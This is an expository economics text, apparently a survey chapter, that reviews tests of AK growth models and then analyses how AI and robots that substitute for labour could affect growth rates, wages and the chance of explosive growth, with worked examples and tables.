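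American growth was steady for more than a century. Jones fitted a straight line to the logarithm of GDP per person between 1880 and 1929 and extended it to 1987, where the forecast was only about 5 percent too high. In his later *The Facts of Economic Growth*, he put average growth at 1.76 percent a year for 1870–1929 and 2.23 percent for 1929–2007. Adding steady technical progress to the AK model would make this record even harder to explain, because a rising A makes growth accelerate.

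But the American case alone is weak evidence. Total investment there rose by only 1.6 points of GDP, which should have added about 0.6 points to growth. Annual growth varies so much that Jones could not rule out an increase of up to 1.9 points between 1880–1929 and 1950–87. Part of the rise in investment may also have gone to replacing equipment, which wears out faster than buildings, and Jones acknowledged that net investment might have no trend. He gave more weight to equipment investment, which had a significant upward trend in 11 of the 14 countries with data.

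He then estimated how long the effect on growth lasts. A permanent one-percentage-point rise in the investment rate was associated with growth about 0.8 points higher in the same year, but almost no extra growth after six years. When he allowed for growth also causing investment, the effect still lasted less than eight years. Output per person ended up about 1.1 percent higher. The Solow model predicts 1.3 to 2 percent, depending on α. In the AK model, output would be 7 percent higher after twenty years, and the gap would still be growing.

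These estimates do not by themselves show that the effect is temporary, because the equations behind them assume that it is. Jones made that assumption after finding no sign of a permanent effect in a separate test. An effect that ends within eight years also fits neither the AK model nor the Solow model well, since a Solow economy takes decades to adjust. Part of the effect is probably the business cycle, in which investment and output rise together.

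McGrattan (1998), in *A Defense of AK Growth Models*, replied that Jones had looked at too short a period. She assembled data going back to the nineteenth century for OECD countries and three Asian economies outside the OECD. Periods of high investment roughly coincided with periods of high growth, and the episodes Jones had pointed to, in which investment rose but growth did not, were short-lived. In postwar data covering many more countries than Jones had studied, those that invested more on average also grew faster.

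But investment and growth would also be correlated if growth caused investment. Suppose technology improves faster in some countries than in others, and capital everywhere is worth three years' output. A country growing one percentage point faster must then invest three more percentage points of its output to keep the ratio of capital to output constant. The Solow model thus also predicts the pattern in McGrattan's data, as long as technical progress differs between countries or periods.

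To account for the post-war decades, Ellen McGrattan's "A Defense of AK Growth Models" lets government policies change the amount of capital per unit of output and the hours people work. Investment can then rise without growth rising, because each unit of capital produces less. This reconciles the theory with Jones's test but makes it harder to refute, because the ratio of output to capital, whose constancy distinguished the AK model, can now vary.

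Later tests have produced conflicting results. Hartwig (2009), in *A panel Granger-causality test of endogenous vs. exogenous growth*, used a method that tests whether past values of one variable help predict another. In 20 OECD countries, his results favoured Solow over AK for physical capital but not for human capital. Other economists, using annual data for about 98 countries between 1960 and 1998, found that a higher investment share predicted faster growth of output per worker even in the long run. The samples may explain part of the disagreement, because new machines in poor countries often bring in foreign technology, so investment there can raise growth for as long as there is technology left to import.

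### Soviet investment

Few governments have pushed investment as hard as the Soviet government did. Simon notes in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition* that the Soviet investment rate more than doubled between 1950 and 1987, while growth declined. If A had been constant, growth should have risen steeply.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world, given how much the country invested and how educated its people were. They blamed an unusually low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. They did not blame accumulation itself, since Japan and South Korea had also increased capital much faster than output, and in their estimates Soviet productivity growth had not slowed. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth*, gives their estimate of the elasticity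 as 0.37. At that value, doubling capital per worker cuts the return on capital relative to the wage by a factor of 6.5, compared with a factor of 2 when the elasticity is one.

Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, then found a mistake in Easterly and Fischer's equation. They had meant to let technology improve at a different rate in each decade, but the equation also made the level of technology jump at the start of each new decade. According to Saul, correcting this raised the estimated elasticity to 0.75, with a much wider margin of error. In the corrected estimates, technical progress slowed from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. Beare concluded, in Simon's account, that we can learn almost nothing about the elasticity from the data.

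In their 2008 *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer accepted the correction but reported that a modified model still gave a low elasticity. Saul's estimates cluster around 0.4 with figures from the US Central Intelligence Agency, but replacing the agency's output and labour series with those of the Conference Board, a business research group, raises the estimate to 0.69.

*Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* also points to failing efficiency, estimating that total factor productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s, grew more slowly in each later decade, and was falling by the 1980s. Allen (2001) attributed the slowdown to bad investment decisions and the diversion of research to the military rather than to diminishing returns. Heavy spending on refitting obsolete factories, for example, may add a lot to recorded capital but little to output.

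The Soviet record contradicts an AK model with a fixed A, but it cannot show whether returns to capital diminished or the government wasted the capital. If the government wasted it, a defender of the model could argue that A fell.

### Capital that needed workers

These tests give little support to constant returns to physical capital alone. Such returns would require enormous spillovers, and the rich countries that raised their investment rates after the war did not get the lasting acceleration in growth that constant returns imply. Constant returns to broad capital are harder to reject because, as McGrattan stressed, skills and intangible assets are difficult to measure. Still, the convergence estimates put the exponent on broad capital at about two thirds to 0.8. With exponents in that range, growth in the earlier worked example would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent in 32 to 54 years.

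Aghion and Howitt attributed the AK model's problems to its treatment of new technology as just another kind of capital. Growth theorists turned to models in which research drives growth, but those had a problem too, because ideas were getting harder to find.

Capital needed workers in every economy sampled. French machine tools, Japanese assembly lines and Soviet steelworks all required operators, and each country had a limited number of them. An exponent estimated from such data measures how much more a given workforce produces when it has more equipment, so it depends on what the equipment of the time could do unaided. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, the old estimates would no longer apply, but they would not support constant returns either, because nobody has yet observed an economy with such machines. Jones's test would still be useful in such an economy, since an AK economy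 should grow permanently faster after a permanent rise in its investment rate.

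## How AI could make capital a substitute for labour

Suppose that AI systems and robots could do everything workers do, including building and repairing more robots. An economy could then produce goods with machines alone, with workers alone or with any mixture. The simplest production function for such an economy is

Y = AK + BL

As in the AK model, A is what one unit of capital produces in a year, and B is what one worker produces. Capital and labour are perfect substitutes here, because a fixed amount of capital can always take the place of a worker. Investment adds to capital but not to the workforce, so AK eventually becomes much larger than BL and the economy turns into an AK economy.

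Trammell and Korinek start from this case in the 2025 revision of their survey. They interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.35, a machine working full-time takes just under three years to build another. If every machine did this and 5% wore out each year, their number would double about every 2.3 years. Actual growth is slower because people consume most of what the machines make.

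Let people again save a fifth of output, and let the workers produce 100 units a year between them (BL = 100).

| Capital | Output | Labour's share of income | Growth of capital per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 135 | 74% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 22% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Capital takes 30 years to grow from 100 to 1,000, and reaches 10,000 after 115 years. Growth then approaches the AK rate of 2 percent. Workers earn 100 units throughout, because an extra worker always adds B to output, but their share of income falls toward zero.

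The outcome depends heavily on A. The gross return on American capital is about 11 percent a year. If machines could replace workers but A were only 0.11, investment would add 2.2 percent a year to a large capital stock while wear removed 5 percent. Output in the example would level off at about 179 unless people saved more than 45 percent of it. Machines that can do every job therefore bring lasting growth only if they are also productive relative to their cost. Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth would be rapid unless A is very low.

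### When machines replace workers imperfectly

Robots might do most jobs well and a few clumsily, making capital a good but imperfect substitute for labour. A more general function covers this case:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

When the elasticity of substitution ε is infinite, ρ is one and the function reduces to AK + BL. When ε is above one but finite, ρ lies between zero and one. Dividing by K gives output per unit of capital:

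Y/K = [A^ρ + (BL/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As capital accumulates, BL/K shrinks towards zero. With a positive ρ, the second term vanishes and Y/K falls towards A but never below it. Since capital grows at s(Y/K) − δ, its growth rate falls towards sA − δ. Growth therefore keeps a positive rate forever only if

sA > δ

With ε = 2, so that ρ is one half, and the usual saving rate of 0.2 and depreciation rate of 0.05, the outcome depends on A. If A is 0.35, sA is 0.07, which is above the depreciation rate, so growth falls to 2 percent and stays there. If A is 0.2, sA is only 0.04, and capital stops growing when Y/K reaches 0.25, but by then output is about 90 times what the workers could produce alone.

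With ε below one, ρ is negative and the floor disappears, so lasting growth depends on technology that makes workers more productive. In an earlier version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek draw on work by the American economist William Nordhaus to compare the rate at which capital can accumulate by itself, sA, with the rate at which technology raises workers' productivity, ignoring depreciation. Output grows at the slower of the two rates when ε is below one and capital and labour are gross complements, and at the faster when ε is above one and they are gross substitutes. Easier substitution speeds up growth only if sA is the faster rate.

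### Automation task by task

In 1998 the Israeli economist Joseph Zeira published a model that separates the tasks machines have taken over from those workers still do, a distinction that an elasticity for the whole economy does not show. Output depends on many tasks, with capital doing the automated ones and workers doing the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, the model gives the Cobb-Douglas function, and the capital exponent α is the combined weight of the automated tasks.

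Automation then raises growth directly. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, raising α from one third to two thirds doubles annual growth in output per worker from 1.5 to 3 percent. It also doubles capital's share of income. But automation has been under way since the Industrial Revolution without disturbing the steady growth and income shares that Kaldor described.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, addressed this by making tasks gross complements, with an elasticity σ below one. Output then depends most on the tasks that are done least, which they call weak links. Let b be the share of tasks that machines can do. Capital spreads evenly over these tasks and labour over the others. When σ is one half, the production function simplifies to

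Y = A / [b²/K + (1 − b)²/L]

Suppose A = 1, K = 400 and L = 100. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 then raises output from 320 to 400, because plentiful capital is used in more tasks and scarce workers concentrate on fewer.

In this model, automation has the same effect as making workers more productive and capital less so. Labour enters the formula as L/(1 − b)² and capital as K/b². Moving b from 0.5 to 0.6 raises effective labour from 400 to 625 and cuts effective capital from 1,600 to 1,111, because the same machines are spread over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues showed that if a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, growth can settle at a steady rate with labour still earning about two thirds of income. The model can therefore reconcile a long history of automation with Kaldor's steady shares.

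At b = 1 the labour term disappears and

Y = AK

For any smaller b, output can never exceed AL/(1 − b)², however much capital people build. Full automation removes this ceiling.

Economists disagree about whether b can reach one. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo stress that technology creates new tasks as well as automating old ones. If people have the advantage in the new tasks, b need not rise. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reply that new jobs mostly recombine old elementary tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. They also argue that the brain's computing capacity is finite, so there may be a limit to how complex its tasks can be, which machines could eventually exceed. Trammell and Korinek likewise argue that machines with all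 the underlying human abilities could do any new task that people can.

This is a strong argument about what machines could do, but it leaves open what they would cost, whether customers would accept them in every role, and how quickly automation would proceed. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which the pace of automation depends on the accumulation of data and capital. In this economy, capital and labour can be complements at any given level of automation, but more and more tasks are automated as data and capital accumulate. Capital eventually dominates production, and the economy approaches the AK model.

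### Machines that make machines

Capital can keep growing even if the economy is not fully automated. Suppose machines can make capital goods without workers, while consumption goods still need both capital and labour. If consumption goods have a Cobb-Douglas production function, the economy works like Rebelo's two-sector model, with labour in place of land. Capital grows at a constant rate, and consumption grows more slowly.

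Workers in this economy keep a constant share of the income from consumption goods, so rapid growth need not drive labour's share to zero. But this result requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the consumption sector to be exactly one. If it is higher, labour's share falls towards zero, and if it is lower, the shortage of workers limits consumption however fast capital grows. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat the case as a technical possibility and set it aside.

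People must also be dispensable in making the machines. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, worked out what this requires. Their model distinguishes machines, meaning ordinary equipment, from robots, which do the tasks that people do. Each robot does the work of ν workers, in the robot industry as well as everywhere else. In their main example, the robot industry's output is

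1 / (0.5/k + 0.5/λ)

where k is machines and λ is the amount of work done by people or robots. Even with unlimited machines, output cannot exceed 2λ. One robot supplies ν units of work, so it can make at most 2ν robots in the time that it lasts.

If ν is 0.4, ten robots can make at most eight replacements, so without people the robot industry would dwindle to nothing. If ν is 0.6, they can make up to twelve, and the industry can sustain itself. Ray and Mookherjee call this ability of robots to replace themselves the self-replication condition, and in this example it requires ν to be above one half.

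When the condition fails, robots never become worth building in this economy. Capital accumulation makes labour scarcer and raises wages, but robots need labour, so their cost rises too. Growth stops, and workers keep half of all income. When the condition holds, the cost of a robot cannot exceed about 5.8 times the rent on a unit of machinery if the robot equals one worker, or about 66 times if it equals 0.6 of a worker. A robot that barely meets the condition is very expensive, so the economy must accumulate a lot of capital before robots are worth building.

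Robots do not have to be as good as people at making robots. How good they must be depends heavily on how easily ordinary machines can replace work in the robot industry, where the example assumed an elasticity of one half. With an elasticity of 0.75, ν only has to exceed one eighth, and with an elasticity of one or more, any positive ν is enough. If ν is high enough, growth can continue without technical progress, provided some households are patient enough to keep investing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats financing as a separate condition, because machines may be technically able to reproduce themselves in an economy that saves too little to pay for it. The test sA > δ combines the two conditions, since A depends on technology and s on saving.

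### When a robot worker pays for itself

Even if engineers could build a robot able to do any job, firms would not buy it while workers were cheaper. Robin Hanson, an American economist, modelled the switch from workers to machines in 2001. Trammell and Korinek use a simplified version, in which firms can invest in two forms of capital, equipment and robots:

Y = T E^α (L + R)^(1−α)

T is the level of technology, E the value of equipment, L the number of workers and R the number of robots. Each robot costs c dollars and does the work of one person.

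While there are no robots, all capital is equipment. Another dollar of equipment adds αY/K to output. A robot would add as much as another worker, (1 − α)Y/L, so a dollar spent on robots would add (1 − α)Y/(cL). Assuming that robots and equipment wear out equally fast, robots become the better investment when

K/L > c × α/(1 − α)

With α at one third, the right-hand side is half the cost of a robot, so a robot costing $1,000,000 is worth buying once capital per worker passes $500,000. The condition does not depend on the level of technology, although better technology helps an economy accumulate enough capital to meet it.

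Suppose that capital at this point is worth three years' output. Output per worker is then about 167,000 dollars a year and the wage is about 111,000. A robot produces the same 111,000 dollars' worth of work, a gross return of 11.1 percent on its price, which equals the return on equipment. From then on, firms build robots and equipment together, keeping 500,000 dollars of equipment for every worker or robot. Returns to capital no longer diminish, because each new machine comes with a robot to use it. The production function becomes

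Y = 0.111K + 111,000L

This is the AK + BL economy, derived from an ordinary Cobb-Douglas function. But A is only 0.111, so with a saving rate of 0.2 and depreciation of 0.05, growth stops. Capital settles at 800,000 dollars per worker, with one robot for every five people. Growth from capital alone becomes permanent only if robots cost less than about 296,000 dollars. The table shows how the outcome depends on the cost of robots when technology stays the same.

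| Cost of a robot | Capital per worker at which robots pay | Output per dollar of capital (A) | Long-run growth per year | Wage once robots are in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 0.11 | 0 | $111,000 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 0.32 | 1.5% | $65,000 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 0.52 | 5.3% | $52,000 |
| $30,000 | $15,000 | 1.15 | 18% | $35,000 |

Firms could switch from workers to robots without robots becoming cheaper if general technology improves, because this raises capital per worker and wages. If capital per worker grew 2 percent a year, it would rise from $250,000 to $500,000 in 35 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines able to do all work can be built at any finite cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

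Hanson's own model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives much faster growth. With the price of computers halving every two years, world output grows by 4.3 percent a year while machines only complement workers, and by 45 percent a year once machine workers become worth building. Growth jumps because computers, which start with 2 percent of the weight of inputs in production, also take over labour's 25 percent, so each fall in their price raises output far more.

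To rule out accelerating growth, Hanson also assumed that doubling every input would less than double output, so his economy never becomes AK. If computer prices stopped falling, his formula would give about 4.3 percent growth after the switch, no faster than before. His result supports the claim that replacing workers could raise growth tenfold, but only while computers keep getting cheaper at the assumed rate.

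### The knife-edge objection

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond applied to AI Solow's objection that the AK model needs a capital exponent of exactly one. He was responding to a 2021 report by Tom Davidson and a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on whether AI could make world output grow by 30 percent a year. Hammond called the explosive growth in their models "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". He regards diminishing returns as one of the most basic principles of economics, and expects AI to bring a large but temporary increase in growth.

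Full automation gives capital an exponent of one whatever the value of α. In the robot economy, equipment has the exponent α and work has the exponent 1 − α, so the two add up to one once capital supplies both. This requires only constant returns to scale, which the Solow model already assumes, whereas Frankel's model required a spillover of exactly the right size.

If robots ran a factory and did all its maintenance, investors should be able to double its output by building a second factory with the same robots. In an economy that needs workers, they could copy the building and the machines but would have to hire the second workforce away from other firms.

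This reply assumes that investment can copy every input, including the land, energy and materials the second factory uses. It also assumes that no task still needs a person, and that the economy does not become harder to run as it grows. Hammond made the related point that the benefits a city or firm gains by growing need not carry over to the whole economy, because its growth may harm other places and may cause congestion.

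His analogy with Qatar is less convincing. He suggested that extra AI workers would add less and less, as migrants do in a country that can recruit almost unlimited numbers of them. But that happens when workers are added without enough of everything else, whereas in the copying argument each robot comes with its share of equipment. His evidence that poor countries catch up and economies recover from shocks also comes from economies where machines needed operators.

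Even small departures from constant returns would eventually slow growth. If inputs that nobody can copy had a combined exponent of 0.05, the exponent on capital would be 0.95. An economy that started at 18 percent growth would then slow to 9 percent in about 79 years. Its growth would halve much sooner than that of the economy that started at 2 percent, because rapid accumulation brings on diminishing returns earlier. But its capital would have grown about 20,000-fold in those 79 years.

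### Why wages may rise or fall

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls, if total income grows fast enough. With Y = AK + BL, an extra machine leaves wages unchanged. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration by people with the same mix of skills as the existing population. Such immigration does not change wages in the long run, once investors have built enough equipment for the larger workforce.

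If robots are imperfect substitutes for workers, people specialize in what they do comparatively well, and wages rise with output. When capital accumulation multiplies output by 100 and workers' productivity stays the same, wages rise by a factor of 100^(1/ε), where ε is the elasticity of substitution between robots and labour. Wages rise tenfold if the elasticity is two, but only 58 percent if it is ten.

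Wages can nevertheless fall if AI capital grows faster than the equipment it works with. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI combines with labour, and the two use ordinary capital. If ordinary capital is fixed and AI can replace workers easily enough, more AI lowers wages because it uses equipment that workers would otherwise use. With a capital exponent of one third, this happens when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above three.

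Cheaper robots can also lower wages permanently, as the table of robot costs shows, because firms put more of their capital into robots and less into equipment for people to use. Better general technology pushes wages up. In the model behind the table, if total factor productivity rises by 1 percent a year, wages fall whenever the number of robots a dollar can buy rises by more than 3 percent a year.

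The path to full automation matters as well. Korinek and Suh found that wages first rise and then fall as automation advances with a given amount of capital. The task economy with 400 units of capital and 100 of labour illustrates this:

| Share of tasks machines can do (b) | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 250 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 2.56 | 64% |
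| 0.7 | 471 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 0.8 or more | 500 | 1.00 | 20% |

At first, automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later, workers crowd into too few tasks. When the share of tasks automated, b, reaches 0.8, each automated task has as much capital as each human task has labour. Beyond that point, firms use some workers alongside machines in automated tasks, and output is A(K + L), so one more machine and one more worker add the same amount to output. The economy thus starts to behave like the AK model while a fifth of tasks still require people.

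More capital can reverse the fall in the wage. If capital grows from 400 to 900 while b stays at 0.8, labour becomes scarce again and the wage rises from 1.00 to 3.24. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. When b reaches 1, the wage returns to 1.00 however much capital there is.

In their simulations, if it takes 20 years for machines to become able to do every task, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that machines cannot do, and wages collapse but start to recover after about nine years.

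Output in the fully automated economies eventually grows by 18 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in the scenario without full automation. These figures depend on generous assumptions about capital and saving. Each year, a unit of capital produces half a unit of output and a tenth of the capital stock wears out. Households respond to the high return by saving 56 percent of their income. If they saved 20 percent, investment would in the long run only replace worn-out capital, and growth would fall to zero.

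If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on how fast tasks are automated. With the same parameters, Korinek and Suh's formula implies that when up to 9 percent of the remaining tasks are automated each year, long-run wage growth is twice that percentage. Automating 1 percent a year gives wage growth of 2 percent, and automating 9 percent gives 18 percent. Automating more than 9 percent a year reduces wage growth. If more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks are automated each year, capital cannot grow fast enough to keep up with automation, and wages collapse and stagnate.

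Ray and Mookherjee also found that wages could rise without limit while labour's share tended to zero. This requires that people in some occupations remain very productive relative to robots even when robots do almost all the work, and that retraining does not become too expensive. Otherwise, the cost of a robot limits wages. Scarce land or materials would make low wages more likely, while automated research could raise wages by making everything more productive.

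Wages are also only one source of income. Hanson pointed out that people who kept a constant fraction of all capital could quickly grow richer even as their wages fell with the price of computers. People who owned no capital would have no income from it to offset their falling wages.

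## When growth stays constant, accelerates or becomes infinite

How fast the owners of capital would grow richer depends on how output grows after full automation. Output might grow forever at a constant percentage rate, grow at a rate that keeps rising, or become infinite at a definite date. The three outcomes look alike at first but have different causes.

### Three patterns of growth

Let Y₀ be today's output, Y output t years from now, and r today's growth rate. In the simplest pattern the growth rate never changes:

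growth = r, so that Y = Y₀e^(rt)

Output that grows at a constant rate curves upwards on an ordinary graph but follows a straight line on a logarithmic graph, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies output by ten.

Alternatively, the growth rate may rise by a constant percentage h each year:

growth = re^(ht)

If r and h are both 2 percent, output grows by 4 percent a year after 35 years, 8 percent after 70 and 16 percent after 105. The line now bends upwards even on the logarithmic graph, but output stays finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion.

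In what they call a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. The simplest equation makes the growth rate depend on output itself:

growth = r(Y/Y₀)^p

where p is a positive number. Solving it gives Y = Y₀/(1 − prt)^(1/p), which becomes infinite when t = 1/(pr). With r at 2 percent and p at one half, this happens in 100 years. Growth is 4 percent a year after 50 years, 20 percent after 90 and 200 percent after 99. On either kind of graph, output climbs towards a vertical line at year 100 without ever crossing it. Each doubling of output takes 29 percent less time than the one before. The first takes 29 years and the next ones 21, 15 and 10, and the endless series adds up to 100.

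Growth can speed up as output rises without output ever becoming infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, although he applies it to the capability of AI systems and not to economic output. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of output, each doubling adds the same number of percentage points to growth. Suppose that growth starts at 2 percent and each doubling adds one point. The first three doublings take 28, 20 and 15 years, almost the same as in the Type II example. Later doublings shorten more slowly than in that example, and their total length has no limit, so output is finite at every date. An economist with 64 years of data could hardly tell the two economies apart, though the Type II economy would be about 35 years from infinite output.

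Aghion and colleagues interpret the technological "singularity" predicted by the novelist Vernor Vinge as a Type II explosion, and the one the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects around 2045 as Type I. Economic forecasters more often define explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30 percent a year, which would multiply output almost fourteenfold in a decade. An economy can meet that definition while growing at a constant rate.

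### Machines that keep improving

In a fully automated economy with a fixed A, growth is constant at sA − δ. With the usual saving rate of 0.2, depreciation of 0.05 and A of 0.35, that is 2 percent a year. If A were 1.75, so that machines could build copies of themselves in under seven months, growth would be 30 percent a year but still constant.

For growth to accelerate, A has to keep rising. Because output is A times K, its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If technology raises A at a rate g, then

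growth = g + sA − δ

As in the Solow model, technical progress raises output both directly and through the extra capital people build. If A starts at 0.35 and grows at a rate g of 2 percent a year, output grows by 4 percent a year at first, 11 percent after 35 years and 25 percent after 70. In a Solow economy with a capital exponent of one third, the same technical progress would produce steady output growth of 3 percent a year.

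A would not necessarily rise. In rich economies, technical progress has mainly made workers more productive, since labour was the scarce input. Trammell and Korinek argue that once machines could do all workers' jobs and were far more plentiful than workers, inventors would gain most by improving machines. Their argument covers only the direction of progress, not its speed. If A rose by 0.9 percent a year, the recent rate for total factor productivity in American business, growth would take about 176 years to reach 30 percent.

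### When output improves the machines

Output can become infinite if a rise in output also raises A. Automated research could have this effect, because a larger economy can pay for more of it. In *Data-Driven Automation*, the economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia derive the same effect from production itself. AI systems learn from records of work, such as call transcripts and law firms' case files, and more production creates more of these records. More data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take over others, which raises output and generates more data.

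Data in this model have diminishing returns. Suppose that doubling the data raises A by 19 percent. If capital were fixed, growth would fade towards zero, because each further improvement would need much more data than the last. But production adds to the data, and investment adds to capital. Doubling capital alone doubles output, while doubling both capital and data multiplies output by 2.38. Together, the two inputs that the economy can accumulate therefore have increasing returns.

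To explain their result, the three economists use a simple case in which A is proportional to Y^ω, where ω is a positive number. The growth rate of A is then ω times that of output. Putting this in place of g in the growth formula and solving gives

growth = (sA − δ)/(1 − ω)

If capital and data double together, the figures above imply an ω of 0.2, so each doubling of output raises A by 15 percent. The table compares this economy with one in which A is fixed and one in which A rises by 2 percent a year. All three start with A at 0.35.

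| Years after full automation | Growth, A fixed | Growth, A rising 2% a year | Growth, A rising with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 35 | 2% | 11% | 5% |
| 70 | 2% | 25% | 14% |
| 90 | 2% | 39% | 46% |
| 100 | 2% | 49% | about 2,300% |

When A rises with output, output becomes infinite shortly after year 100. Yet for almost 90 years, this economy grows more slowly than the one whose technology improves at a steady 2 percent. Knowing whether an explosion is Type I or Type II is therefore of little help in predicting growth in the first few decades.

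In the simple case, the feedback can also run in reverse. If A starts at 0.11, investment is too low to replace the capital that wears out, so output shrinks and A falls with it. The full model in *Data-Driven Automation* avoids this because data never wear out and workers can produce even when machines are scarce, so data keep accumulating. It also needs fewer assumptions than earlier work by William Nordhaus, who assumed that capital's productivity would keep growing and that capital was a gross substitute for labour.

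The model assumes that data can raise the productivity of machines without limit. This is doubtful, because much of the benefit of data comes from reducing mistakes, and a machine that makes none cannot improve in that way. The theorem also gives no date for the explosion. When the amount of capital is fixed, automation in the model slows down and leaves a long tail of tasks to workers.

### What an infinite result means

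In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a Type II curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. A month before that date, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) noted that the world's population was still finite.

One explanation for the long acceleration is that more people had more ideas, which raised output and allowed the population to grow further. In rich countries this feedback broke down in the late nineteenth century, when families began to have fewer children as they became richer, a change the curve left out. Likewise, when a growth model reaches infinity at some date, something missing from the model must take over before then. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes the infinity will happen.

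Simple models leave out delays. In a Type II explosion, doubling times shrink towards zero, so the time needed to turn output into better machines must do the same. If each round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date. Ord concludes that output-like quantities then cannot become infinite, however large each improvement is. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for AI systems that improve AI software. With a fixed delay, the growth rate can still rise exponentially, but capability is finite at every date. Delays in building factories and power stations could similarly turn a Type II explosion in output into a Type I explosion.

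Solow had a different complaint about models with infinite output. He thought that claiming a quantity will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas" was very different from claiming it will eventually pass any limit. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, replied that good theories often hold only within a limited range. Newton's mechanics, for example, works well for slow objects but fails near the speed of light. A growth model could likewise be accurate for decades before physical limits made it useless.

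This is a good answer to the charge that the models are absurd, but it leaves open how much output can grow before they stop applying. Both accelerating economies in the table grow about 16 percent a year when output reaches 100 times its starting level. If physical limits became binding at that point, neither economy would ever reach 30 percent annual growth, although both would if the limits became binding only at 100,000 times the starting level.

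But a limit on technology need not end growth. Davidson points out that if A reached a ceiling in a fully automated economy, growth would settle at sA − δ. If that ceiling were ten times the initial A of 0.35, the economy would grow 65 percent a year for as long as the other conditions held.

### Four premises of the explosive-growth argument

The argument that AI would make growth accelerate without limit has four premises:

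- Technology keeps improving. If A stops rising, growth becomes constant.
- Machines can do every essential task. If they cannot, the number of workers available for the remaining tasks can limit output.
- No other input is fixed. If production also depends on a fixed supply of land, for example, capital may again have diminishing returns.
- People keep reinvesting output and buying what the machines produce. Otherwise firms have neither the means nor a reason to build more machines.

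If all four hold, growth accelerates without limit. For output to become infinite, it must also feed back into A strongly and quickly enough.

For growth to reach 30 percent, the premises have to hold only until then, and a few human tasks or a small dependence on land might not matter in that time, but the speed of the process matters much more. In the economy where A rises by 2 percent a year, growth reaches 30 percent after about 78 years, so full automation in 2030 would bring explosive growth in about 2108. Doubling the saving rate to 40 percent would shorten the wait to 43 years. If saving stayed at 20 percent but A rose by 5 percent a year, the wait would be 29 years. Cheaper robots would also bring the date forward by raising the initial A.

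### Early estimates of the probability

Tom Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organization that wanted to know whether economics ruled out a transformation by AI this century. He used the threshold of 30 percent growth a year.

He based much of his case on history. In the data he used, world growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. He attributed much of this acceleration to the feedback between population and ideas. AI systems that could replace workers would restore that feedback, because an economy can use extra output to build more of them. One objection is that no country has ever grown by 30 percent a year. He replied that the same reasoning in 1750 would have ruled out growth of 3 percent.

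The historical evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. Estimates of output before about 1500 are very uncertain, and Davidson accepted that growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. In that case, growth may have risen in a single slow step around the Industrial Revolution instead of accelerating continuously. A curve that his colleague David Roodman fitted to the long record reaches infinity in 2047, but models of this kind imply that world growth should already have been about 7 percent a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Davidson attributed this gap to the broken link between output and population. If he was right, the record supports explosive growth only if AI systems can take the place of additional people.

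In his conclusion, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He gave sufficiently advanced AI a more than 30 percent chance of arriving in time and a more than one-third chance of then causing explosive growth, and multiplied the two. Elsewhere in the report, he gave his own estimate as about 30 percent. The economists in a survey he cited were far more sceptical, and each thought it at least 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But they had not been asked about advanced AI, and they did not specialise in long-run forecasting.

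Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used almost the same threshold. World output in a year had to exceed 130 percent of its highest previous level, so a rapid recovery from a disaster would not count. Besides the feedback from research, they gave two reasons why growth might pass the threshold even without lasting acceleration.

One was that firms could build digital workers very quickly. In their calculation technology is constant, and firms invest in ordinary capital and in computers that do the work of people. With American figures for capital and the workforce, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the computing power that replaces one worker costs less than

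150,000 × s^(10/7) dollars

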